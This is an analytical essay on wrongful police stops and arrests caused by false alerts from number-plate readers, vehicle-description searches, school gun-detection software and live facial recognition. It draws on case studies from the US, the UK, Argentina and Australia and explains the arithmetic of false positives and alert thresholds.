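Atlanta Black Star's *What Is All You Doing, Man?* describes the stop based on Upchurch's lawsuit and police video. Officer Adrian Wilson took cover behind his car door, pointed his gun at the truck and told Upchurch to turn off the engine and throw out the keys. He then called for backup and read the truck's real plate number to the dispatcher. According to the lawsuit, he knew at that point that the number did not match the alert, and the dispatcher gave him information showing the truck wasn't stolen.

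He carried on because the way Upchurch was behaving made him believe "there was something more to the situation". When other officers arrived, he told them Upchurch was not complying but did not mention the plate. They aimed their guns at the truck while he fetched his dog.

Accounts of the next few seconds differ. In a statement reproduced with the video in *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*, police said that Upchurch was "not fully compliant". WTOL, a Toledo television station, reported that he got out, walked away and refused to get on the ground. According to Atlanta Black Star, the video shows him asking why police had stopped him, walking towards the grass at the side of the road and starting to kneel when Wilson released the dog.

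The dog bit him. Police took him to hospital and then to jail, and charged him with resisting arrest and obstructing official business. Three months later, Wilson added a charge of failing to comply with a lawful order. All three charges were gone by the end of August 2024.

Police stopped Upchurch because of a report of a stolen car, but they held him because of how he reacted to being at gunpoint. An innocent person has more reason than a thief to be confused by such a stop and to demand an explanation, and officers can easily mistake that for defiance.

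The department found in an internal investigation that Wilson had used the dog within policy, and reprimanded him only for failing to check the plate. Police Chief Michael Troendle said that "a different course of action might have produced a more favorable outcome" and that the department was revising its policies and training on dogs. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the arrest unwarranted and inhumane.

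This separates two decisions that should be considered together. If Wilson had acted on the plate number he read out, there would have been no reason to fetch the dog, regardless of the policy on dogs.

Upchurch had sought at least $75,000. He settled for $35,000, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. That is less than 2 per cent of what Aurora paid Gilliam's family. His injuries left him unable to lift heavy objects or drive a forklift, so he could not work. He sold the truck to pay his rent, lost his home anyway and moved in with his mother, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed*. He gave up his own two dogs because he no longer felt comfortable around them.

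### A homicide alert nobody removed

At about 4:45 p.m. on August 6, 2026, police from Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell on Interstate 94 because a Flock camera had flagged her car in connection with a homicide in Milwaukee. Officers surrounded the car with their guns drawn, ordered her out, and handcuffed her and her passenger. They then called the Milwaukee police, who said they no longer needed the car or anyone in it.

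A suspected link to a killing is the most serious reason for drawing guns in these cases. Reading the plate would not have helped Newell, because only a call to Milwaukee before the stop would have exposed the mistake. An officer following a possible murder suspect on a motorway may not want to wait for the answer.

FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* reports that Brookfield's police chief, Christopher Garcia, said his officers' actions were "consistent" with the information they had. The Milwaukee police accepted that their staff had failed to remove the alert and said this was not a Flock problem, but they did not explain how they would prevent it from happening again. When the station asked Flock about its cameras in general, the company stressed that agencies control their own data.

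Garcia has a stronger defence than police had in Sherwood or Toledo, so Milwaukee bears more responsibility. Newell said Milwaukee officers had stopped her at gunpoint earlier the same week, towed her car and let her go without explaining why. If so, the department that controlled the alert left it in place even after releasing her, and another police force could still find it.

Newell said she was afraid to reach for her phone to call her mother, thinking "if I make a sudden move, it's gonna be over". She has since hired a lawyer and says she lost two jobs because of the stop (Jones, 2026, *Milwaukee woman retains attorney after Flock camera database error*).

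A bad entry can begin with a clerical mistake. In Colorado, a man named Pettison told Denver police that someone had stolen items from his work van, but the officer recorded the van itself as stolen. A month later, plate readers detected it in Larimer County, and officers made a felony stop and handcuffed Pettison and a colleague, 9NEWS reported.

### Two negative checks in Gunnison

Just after midnight on September 27, 2026, Kimberly Yadon was driving her 15-year-old daughter, Ayana Yadon-Smith, and a boy of the same age home from a school bonfire in Gunnison, Colorado. Officer Chester Morris got a Flock alert for a stolen vehicle on his work phone. The plate in the alert differed from Yadon's by one character.

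Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) bases its account on the police report and body camera video. Morris wrote that the picture was dark and blurry and that the third character looked to him like a K, as on Yadon's car. He asked a dispatcher to run the plate, who found no record of a stolen car. He then asked for another search with the letter O in place of a zero, which also found nothing.

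He kept following the car, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, and made a felony stop. He drew his handgun and ordered the passengers out one at a time. Then he recognised Yadon-Smith from his work at her school and lowered the gun. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle. I know these kids," he told the deputies. One deputy replied that he had also run the plate and found no record.

In Sherwood, the dispatcher's answer came too late to prevent the stop. In Gunnison, Morris had checked twice and received the correct answer both times, but he drew his gun anyway. A rule requiring officers to check the live database would not have prevented the Gunnison stop unless it also required them to accept the result.

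Morris apologised at the scene, and Yadon and her daughter say the department later apologised and blamed the alert. After the stop, the dispatcher told Morris that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The camera probably misread the plate, as Focal News reports, but Morris's own reading of a blurry picture clearly contributed to the error.

The local reporting supports the main facts. 9NEWS had obtained the police report and video, and it also reported, as summarised by lamplighter (2026) in *Police Pull over Mom and 2 Teens at Gunpoint After Flock Alert*, that Morris kept following the car after the dispatcher found no record. The two accounts probably rest on the same documents, so they don't independently confirm each other. But two days after the stop, well before either story appeared, the police department announced that it had identified "significant concerns". It later stopped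 responding to Flock alerts, and the county had already voted to end its contract.

### What is known about race

Denise Green, Brittney Gilliam's family and Brandon Upchurch are Black. In the Gunnison case, Yadon is white, while her daughter and the boy are Black. Morris patted down the boy and searched no one else. Yadon and her daughter question whether race affected the stop.

Jalopnik contrasts Gilliam and Upchurch with two white drivers, Feder and Kyle Dausman, whom police spoke to politely. Dausman is a Colorado man whose plate kept matching someone else's arrest warrant. The second time officers in Cherry Hills Village stopped him, one recognised him and quickly let him go.

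The contrast is troubling, but four drivers are too few to establish a pattern. The stops also differed in other ways, including the police force and the suspected offence. The Institute for Justice's list includes more cases but does not record drivers' race, so it can't show whether Black drivers are more likely to face guns after a false alert.

Aurora's chief denied that officers had profiled Gilliam's family. "It was a hit that came through the system," Wilson told KOAA, a Colorado television station. She had a point about the alert, because a plate reader compares characters and has no information about the driver's race. But race could still affect what officers do next, because they choose whether to draw a gun, use handcuffs or search someone, and by then they can usually see who is in the car.

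Race could also affect who triggers a false alert. If police put more cameras in Black neighbourhoods, or if cars are stolen more often there and local police are slow to clear the records, Black drivers will trigger more false alerts even though the software treats every plate alike.

The figures from Oak Park come closest to giving a rate of mistaken stops by race. Black drivers accounted for 28 of the 37 stops in Barnhart's count and 14 of the 15 mistakes, so half the stops of Black drivers were mistakes, compared with at most one of the other nine stops. If mistakes had fallen evenly across all the stops, about 11 of the 15 would have involved Black drivers, and the difference between 11 and 14 is small enough to be due to chance.

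The figure of 28 stops out of 37 is more striking, but it is hard to interpret without knowing who drives past the cameras. The village's population is a poor guide because many of the drivers live elsewhere. The count also doesn't include how often officers drew their guns, so it can't show whether they treated Black drivers more harshly after stopping them.

This kind of mistake can also happen without cameras. In July 2023, police in Frisco, Texas, held a Black family from Arkansas at gunpoint because an officer had made an error with their plate. Two officers aimed their guns at a 13-year-old boy whose hands were up, according to Associated Press' *Family mistakenly held at gunpoint by Texas police*. Any racial difference in how police conduct high-risk stops could therefore carry over to stops that begin with an alert. To measure that difference, a department would have to record every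 such stop, including those that ended without incident, and note the driver's race, the force officers used and whether the alert was right.

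## When a similar car is taken for the wanted car

Police often have no plate number to put on a hot list. For example, a victim may remember only that the attacker left in a red sports car. Police can then run a vehicle-signature search, which looks through stored images for cars that match the description near the place and time of the crime. Most images also show a plate, so an officer who picks out one car can look up its owner and have a suspect's name within minutes.

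This can give police a lead when they would otherwise have none. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave an example on a webinar covered by the trade magazine Government Technology. He said police in Texas uploaded a picture that showed only the side of a car, the search left only one possible match, and officers arrested someone minutes later.

Thousands of cars can share a make and colour, so the set of features that a Flock Safety brochure calls a "unique Vehicle Fingerprint" may not be unique. A dented door or an odd sticker may come close to identifying a car, but witnesses often don't notice such things. Schneier, in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 presentation in which the company offered police a way to "build stronger cases with less information upfront", but a case that starts with less information is weaker until somebody adds more.

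Flock Safety's *Not All LPRs Are Created Equal* also says that matching vehicle features reduces false positives. That is plausible when police have a plate number, since a grey truck's plate on a burgundy Lexus suggests a misread. Without a plate number, police have only the features to search by, so nothing in the search can show that a matching car is the wrong one.

### How many cars fit a description

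Suppose a city has a million cars. One in 5,000 is a particular Italian model, and a quarter of those are red, which makes 50 cars. If police know only that the wanted car is a red one of that model, each of the 50 has a 2 per cent chance of being it, even if the software labels every car perfectly. If the wanted car were a black SUV of a popular model that makes up one car in 200, and a fifth of those were black, there would be 1,000 candidates.

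Searching by time and place reduces the number of matching cars. Suppose each of these cars has a one in 50 chance of passing a camera in the half-hour after the crime. A search for the red model would then find, on average, about one car unconnected to the crime, and a search for the black SUV would find about 20.

A search that returns one car is more dangerous than one that returns 20, because a single result can seem to be the wanted car, while an officer with 20 candidates knows there is more work to do. If the wanted car had only an even chance of passing a camera, a search that finds exactly one red car is as likely to have found the wrong car as the right one.

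### The red Alfa Romeo in San Diego

On the afternoon of November 26, 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, San Diego police answered a call about an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. Ten minutes later, officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo. The driver fled on the wrong side of the road, then north on Interstate 5, at up to 100 miles per hour. Officers lost the car near Little Italy and never got a clear look at its plate.

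*Flock license plate reader falsely links San Diego man to crime* (Marx and Hargrove, 2026) describes what happened next, largely from police reports. Twenty-three seconds after officers tried to stop the wanted car, a Flock camera five miles away in Old Town photographed a red Alfa Romeo. Ariel Beltran was driving it to a cigar lounge, with Hugo Parra as a passenger.

A car would have to average about 780 miles per hour to cover five miles in 23 seconds. Even at 100 miles per hour, the trip would take three minutes.

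Detective Gary Gonzales, who had taken part in the chase, received the photograph and wrote that he recognised the car by its red paint and black tinted windows. Interstate 5 leads from Little Italy towards Old Town, so the car had turned up roughly where the suspect seemed to be going, but too early.

| What police had | What they apparently inferred | What should have given them pause |
|---|---|---|
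| A photograph of a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows | This was the car they had chased | The time and place of the photograph |
| A heavy-set Hispanic man getting out of the car | He was the man the victim had described | He wore a white hoodie, and the victim had described a grey one |
| The victim's statement that he recognised Parra by his jacket, beard and skin colour | Parra was the gunman | Police had brought the victim to men they had found through the car |
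| Denials from all the men, and no weapon in the car | The men were lying and had got rid of the gun | Police could have checked the men's route against other cameras and their phones |

Only the time and place of the photograph were conclusive. A gunman can change his hoodie or throw away a gun. A victim's identification is often enough for an arrest, but this one depended on the camera, because police would have had no reason to show the victim these men without the photograph. A person who sees a suspect already held by police may well also assume that officers have other evidence.

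Police arrested Parra, Beltran and a friend, and took Parra and Beltran to jail. Beltran posted bail the next day and spent several days calling and emailing the detective to protest his innocence. Parra, who was on probation, could not afford bail. He spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Times of San Diego. 10News' *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that, according to the men's lawsuit, he was released in mid-December, which would make his stay closer to three weeks.

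Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The city rejected the men's claims for $1.5 million each, and they sued in August 2026. The city has declined to comment, so the public doesn't know whether officers overlooked the time on the photograph or had an explanation for it.

### A black Durango in Florida

The times helped Lindsey Isaacs less. Isaacs, 23, spent 13 days in jail in Volusia County, Florida. On October 4, 2025, the driver of a Dodge Durango caused a crash on Interstate 4 that killed three people, and drove away. Troopers used witnesses' descriptions to search Flock's images and found Isaacs' black Durango. A camera about three miles west of the crash site had photographed it heading toward the site at 9:51 p.m., two minutes before the collision, according to a sworn affidavit attached to the State of Florida's *State's Motion to Intervene and Response to Petition for Writ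 of Replevin* (2026).

Three miles in two minutes is 90 miles per hour, which is plausible for a car that one witness estimated was going 100 to 115. FlaglerLive reported that Isaacs also told troopers she had not gone anywhere after 6:30 that evening and someone must have stolen her car, although a shop's video showed her with it at 8:08. The troopers therefore had better grounds for suspicion than the San Diego police did.

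They also had evidence pointing to someone else. A 911 caller had described a maroon Durango and given part of its plate, 458, which is not in Isaacs' plate, RJVN10. Another witness had the full plate number. Neither account appears in her arrest report, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*.

Investigators later concluded that witnesses had probably mistaken maroon for black on a dark stretch of road, according to ClickOrlando's *Wrong woman jailed in deadly I-4 hit-and-run* (2026). If so, a search for black Durangos would probably have missed the right car and returned only cars not involved in the crash.

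The Florida Highway Patrol kept Isaacs' Durango for six months before arresting her in April 2026. Its warrant covered the car's event data recorder, which can store the speed at impact, but the search inventory lists only swabs, water bottles and rolling papers. After her arrest, a second team from the same agency found no damage suggesting the car had been in a crash.

Prosecutors dropped the case on May 22. Late that night, officers booked Alisa Montalvo, who owned a maroon Durango with the plate 4589XQ, into jail on charges over the crash. This time investigators used the recorder, which showed that the airbags deployed seconds after the car reached 112 miles per hour.

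### A class in Atlanta and a parcel near Denver

A car can also be near a crime when it happens and have nothing to do with it. In November 2023, someone shot a driver in a road-rage incident near Clark Atlanta University. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clark Atlanta student released from jail* reported that police said Flock had picked up Ladavious McNair's car in the area around that time. McNair was a doctoral student at the university and was in class, so his car had an ordinary reason to be nearby.

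Police arrested McNair almost a year later, in October 2024, and he spent 30 days in jail. The judge who dismissed the case said prosecutors had held evidence that cleared him for nearly a year, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘An Apology … Might Not Do’* (2024). The camera may not have been the main cause. 11Alive's *'It was traumatizing'* reported that the gunman had the same name as McNair, and McNair's lawyers have since accused the detective of knowingly pursuing the wrong man.

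The Denver-area case began with a stolen parcel worth $25 at most. In September 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman went to Chrisanna Elser's home with a court summons because Flock cameras had recorded her green Rivian truck in Bow Mar around the time of the theft. He told her the case was "a lock", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. He had doorbell video of the thief but refused to show it to her. She later saw the video, which showed the thief running away and not getting into a truck.

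The police chief, Bret Cottrell, said that after a crime his officers check the cameras to see who was in town, but that the cameras can't show the people inside a car. A list of everyone who drove through town is a reasonable place to start, but Milliman treated Elser's name on it as proof, when she had been visiting her tailor.

### Why these mistakes lead to jail

A plate error usually ends at the roadside, because officers have no further reason to hold the driver once they read the correct plate or learn that the owner has recovered the car. Brandon Upchurch went to jail after the misread in Toledo, but on charges about his behavior during the stop.

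When police suspect a car because it resembles the wanted one, they can't confirm or rule out the match by reading its plate, since they have no number to compare it with. The driver has to show where he was at the time of the crime, which may require phone records, video or a statement from a professor. Officers at the roadside may be unable to check this evidence, and may not want to release a possible gunman while they try.

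The crimes also tend to be more serious than car theft. Once prosecutors have charged someone with a shooting or a fatal crash, release depends on bail, a judge or a new review of the evidence. Beltran and Parra were in the same car and faced the same mistake, but Beltran could afford bail and went home the next day. Elser never went to jail, probably because the case involved a $25 parcel and the suspect was a financial adviser.

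The Institute for Justice also lists the case of Maurice Walters, who spent 12 days in a Florida jail in 2024 after a Flock camera led police to confuse his car with one from an earlier chase.

### Whether the cameras can clear a suspect

Supporters of plate readers reply that the same images can prove innocence, and Alex Coolman, the lawyer for Parra and Beltran, agrees. "Flock has the potential to be exculpatory, too," he told 10News. According to the lawsuit, a search for Beltran's plate would have shown that he drove straight from an apartment complex to the cigar lounge.

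The San Diego case supports this reply best. The photograph that led police to Beltran's car also proved that it was the wrong car, and police had the photograph before they arrested anybody.

The reply is weaker in Florida. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that a time-distance analysis by Isaacs' lawyer helped to clear her, but the published camera times alone do not rule her out. The cameras might have been more useful for finding the right driver. Flock lets police search by partial plate, so troopers could have looked for a Durango with 458 in its plate number, though that would have worked only if Montalvo had passed a camera.

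In the other two cases, the camera record could not have cleared either of them. McNair's car was near the shooting, but his professor and the victim helped show that he wasn't. Elser had driven through Bow Mar, and she cleared herself with her truck's video and GPS records, images from the tailor's shop and her phone's location history. Cottrell voided the summons and complimented her work ("nicely done btw").

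A read can rule out a suspect only if it places the car too far from the scene at the time of the crime. A read near the scene can't show whether the driver committed the crime. The lack of a read elsewhere proves nothing, because the car may not have passed a camera.

Suspects also depend on police to check evidence that could clear them. Beltran could not search Flock's images himself, and the detective did not act on his calls. Milliman told Elser to bring her video to court, and body-camera footage shows him yelling at her on the phone when she said she had evidence, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*.

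The images may not last long enough either. Under Flock's old default of 30 days, any reads that might have helped McNair would have been deleted about 10 months before his arrest, unless police had saved them. The new seven-day default protects drivers' privacy, but it also leaves an innocent suspect only a week to have the evidence saved.

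## Alerts about guns and faces

Software that looks for guns or faces has to estimate how closely an object resembles a gun, or one face resembles another, because guns and faces can't be checked one character at a time, as an officer can check a number plate against a hot list. Somebody has to decide how close the resemblance must be for the software to send an alert.

### From a video frame to a gun alert

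Gun detection software analyzes video from ordinary security cameras. The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, buys its system from Omnilert and runs it on all 9,500 school cameras, The Baltimore Banner reported. The software searches single frames for people and the objects around them. It scores each object by how much it resembles a gun and sends out the picture if the score passes a set threshold.

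A person then looks at the picture. In Baltimore County, trained school safety staff either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody needs to act. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 staff and community update* (2025).

The system needs reviewers because it examines so many frames. Suppose it checks one frame a second from each camera for 10 hours a day, or 342 million frames daily. If it wrongly detects a gun in one frame out of 100 million, it will send three or four false alerts a day. Guns in schools are rare, so nearly all the alerts will be wrong. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police.

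### From a passing face to an alert

Live face recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people police are looking for. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes the steps used in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. The software finds a face in the video, turns its features into a template and compares the template with the list, producing a similarity score for each comparison. If a score passes the threshold, officers get an alert. They look at the two images, the score and conditions such as the lighting before deciding whether to speak to the person. Under the force's rules, an alert is not by itself grounds for an arrest. If there is no match, the system deletes the template immediately.

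Doubling the length of a watchlist roughly doubles the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off a false alert, because the software compares each face with everyone on the list. If two strangers have a one in 100 million chance of matching, and the list has 10,000 people, the passer-by's chance is about one in 10,000.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a face match flags more of the people on the watchlist, but also more people who aren't on it. The hypothetical figures below assume that 100,000 people pass a camera and that 20 of them are on the watchlist.

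| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 100 | 84% |
| Middle | 17 | 3 | 5 | 23% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 0.2 | 2% |

At the high setting, police would get one false alert for every five crowds of this size, but they would miss eight of the 20 people they wanted. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better software can reduce both.

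As with number plates, the share of alerts that are false depends on how rare wanted people are in the crowd. If the crowd contained two wanted people instead of 20, about three-quarters of the alerts at the middle setting would be false. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, calculates that if a system looking for one suspect wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of 100,000 innocent people, an alert has a 99 per cent chance of being false.

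The arithmetic is right, but it uses an error rate far higher than the one police reported from the Western Australian trial. The cameras there scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Police gave the error rate as 0.00065 per cent of faces, but 3 per cent of alerts were wrong, and that figure is more useful to an officer about to approach someone. The targets were also more common than a single suspect in a crowd, since police identified 146 registered sex offenders during the trial.

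Early results in London were much worse. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* reports that in 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch put the Metropolitan Police's failure rate at 98 per cent and said the force had misidentified 95 people at the previous year's Notting Hill Carnival. The claim that most face alerts are wrong was true of London then, but the force's recent figures don't support it.

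A low false-alert rate doesn't show that a system is useful, because police can't count the wanted people who walk past undetected. Police on London's railways spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Its error rate per face was lower than Western Australia's.

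A school may set a low alert threshold and rely on reviewers to catch the many false alerts, because a missed gun could lead to deaths within minutes. Police can more easily accept a high threshold because they can usually try again another day if they miss a wanted person.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with friends, eating Doritos after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, its safety manager and a county police employee who works with schools had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

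The principal, Kate Smith, had also received the alert by text. Smith opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, but didn't notice the separate text cancelling the alert. At 7:17, Smith told the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officers arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

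The officers pointed their guns at Allen and shouted at him to get on the ground, he told The Baltimore Banner. They handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty bag. Allen later said his first thought was "was I about to die?", ABC 17 News reported.

County police had sent armed officers in response to an alert that one of their employees had helped to cancel 17 minutes earlier. Ten of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the police department. But the precinct had heard about the gun from the school's officer, whose call probably sounded more reliable than an unreviewed computer alert. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the department defended its response and released body-camera footage in which officers can be heard doubting the alert.

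School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended. That is fair for the first two minutes, since the software is supposed to pass doubtful pictures to human reviewers, and the reviewers made the right decision. But the district had also sent the unreviewed picture to a principal who had no part in the review. If principals had received only validated alerts, the false alarm would have ended at 7:06.

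Accounts differ on what the software mistook for a gun. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software doesn't consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. Software can make more mistakes with dark skin even if race isn't one of its inputs, so it needs to be tested on people with different skin tones to settle the matter. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called for help if Allen and his teammates had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

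The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because the district produced no attendance logs.

County councilman Julian Jones called for a review but later commended the schools and the police for their response, The Baltimore Banner reported. The district retrained its staff and kept the system under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027. Another false alarm from the same system disrupted Parkville High School that November, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025), which cites the TV station WBAL.

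### The clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks after the Kenwood stop, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet like a rifle, according to a police report that WKMG News 6 obtained (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025).

The reviewers had recognised the mistake at Kenwood, but in Oviedo they confirmed the threat, Reason reported, and the school went into lockdown. The alert described a man with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway". An officer searched classrooms but found neither the man nor any sign of a disturbance. Dispatchers then looked at the picture more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, according to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*.

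The reviewers' error is easier to excuse than the one at Kenwood, because a teacher who glimpsed a figure in camouflage aiming something down a corridor might also have called the police. But a second look at the same picture raised doubts, and the dispatchers passed them on while the officer was still searching.

The principal, Melissa Laudani, told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", TechSpot reported. Her request puts some of the responsibility on a child when a computer, and then its human reviewers, mistook a clarinet for a weapon. No supplier is known to have lost its contract over the Maryland or Florida false alarm.

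### London's wrongful stop and the court challenge

On February 23, 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

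Brothers are difficult for any face-matching threshold because they tend to look more alike than strangers do. A threshold strict enough to tell them apart may also miss the wanted brother in poor light. A false match is also harder to correct at the scene than a misread plate, because an officer can check a plate without involving the driver, whereas Thompson had to prove that he was not the wanted man.

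Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. They accepted that police could lawfully use the technology, but argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for.

The High Court dismissed their claim on April 21, 2026. The judges found that the policy sufficiently limited that discretion. It allows police to use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or when they have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be in a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to approve each use.

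The ruling concerned a policy adopted in September 2024, more than six months after Thompson's stop, so it did not decide whether police had treated him lawfully. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* argues that such a narrow question all but guaranteed a police victory. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of facial recognition, so the case did not test how often the technology makes mistakes.

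The best evidence on how often face alerts are false comes from the police. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that police arrested 962 people after using the cameras between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the system falsely flagged 10. Police arrested none of the 10 and did not stop four of them. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 per cent of alerts were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives the latest annual figure, 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, or about one for every 250,000 faces.

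Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were black, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the sample is small. Even if 40 per cent of the people passing the cameras had been black, eight or more of the 10 would be black by chance only about once in 80 times.

The threshold may be part of the reason. Police rely on a 2023 laboratory test that found no statistically significant racial differences at a threshold of 0.6. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold introduced racial bias, and that differences too small to be statistically significant can still be unfair in practice. The watchlist could also matter. If it contains a disproportionate number of black people, black passers-by are more likely to resemble somebody on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

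London police are expanding their use of live facial recognition. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, they put cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, compared with one for every 11,300 faces in Western Australia. Police plan to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of the city's busiest shopping streets, in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

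Big Brother Watch wants police to stop using the cameras until Parliament passes a law on them. The government has agreed that a law is needed but has not ordered a halt. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, promised specific legal powers for police and an independent body to enforce standards.

### Buenos Aires and the wrong identity number

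Courts in Buenos Aires stopped a face recognition system that the city had used since April 2019 to compare faces at underground and railway stations with a national list of fugitives. That July, police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola and held him for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city hundreds of kilometres away. The wanted man had the same first name and surname, and the police record contained Ibarrola's identity number by mistake.

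The system used those numbers to get photographs from the national identity registry, so the software probably recognised Ibarrola correctly from his own picture, and the error was in the list. A higher threshold would not have helped him, just as a better plate reader would not have helped Brian Hofer in his rental car.

A digital-rights group sued the city. Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022, amid evidence that the city had requested identity data on people who were not on the fugitive list. In September, another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the oversight its own law required. An appeals court upheld her decision in April 2023 and set conditions for restarting the system, including a study of whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

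The London judges assessed a written policy and found its safeguards adequate. The Buenos Aires courts also had evidence of what officials had done with people's data and which safeguards they had failed to put in place. This made the Argentine challengers' case much stronger, though the ruling left the city a way to restore the system.

### New Orleans and the private camera network

New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live face recognition network, according to Michigan Public (2025). The network belongs to Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras, and more than 200 of them can recognise faces.

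The cameras compare passers-by with a list of about 250 people. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*, some are wanted by police, and Project NOLA itself considers the others involved in violent crime. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records, said staff had added associates of suspected gang members after finding their pictures on social media. An alert could therefore be false even if the software recognises the face correctly, because a private citizen may have guessed wrongly about who belongs on the list.

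The system alerted officers to possible matches through a phone app, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). A 2022 city ordinance limited police face recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee the searches. But according to The Marshall Project (2025), the ordinance was written on the assumption that police would do the searching. Here, a private group ran the cameras and sent officers the results.

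Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025 after The Washington Post asked about the programme. The questions concerned privacy and whether the alerts were legal, so the pause was not a response to a known false match. She then asked the city council to loosen the rules, and the council delayed its decision that September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council eventually refused to pass an ordinance that would have authorised the system.

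Press attention and the council's refusal kept the alerts from gaining legal approval, but police went on using the network. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, cites emails from November 2025 in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to find. The police department dismissed complaints about this by saying that such requests were not a "use" of face recognition, which is hard to take seriously when the officers were asking someone to run a face search for them.

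The emails are better evidence of searches on request than of live alerts. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account and expected to be able to switch Project NOLA back on for the police "soon". This suggests that the official connection was still off. Stanley reasonably presumes that officers were still using the network in April 2026, though the records Wollenweber obtained end in November.

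Project NOLA has no contract with the police department, so the council has no contract to cancel. Officers communicate with the group through personal phones, texts and emails, and many of the cameras are on private property.

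## The case for keeping the cameras and correcting them

A city that removes its camera network ends the false alerts but also loses whatever the cameras contribute to policing. Defenders argue that the cameras find stolen cars and suspects, that they do so better than the alternatives, and that police and suppliers can reduce the errors at an acceptable cost. If all three claims are true, a city should correct its cameras instead of taking them down. According to Reason Foundation's critical reply, *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case in The Atlantic, calling for "smart regulation, not bans".

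### What the cameras find

Cameras in Los Angeles police cars led officers to 337 stolen cars in two months. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) reports that Flock detected more than 20,000 stolen cars and 1,000 missing people nationwide in July 2026. Owners reported over 650,000 vehicles stolen in 2025, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), or about 54,000 a month, so 20,000 would be more than a third of a typical month's thefts. But police may not have recovered every car Flock detected, and some may have been stolen months earlier.

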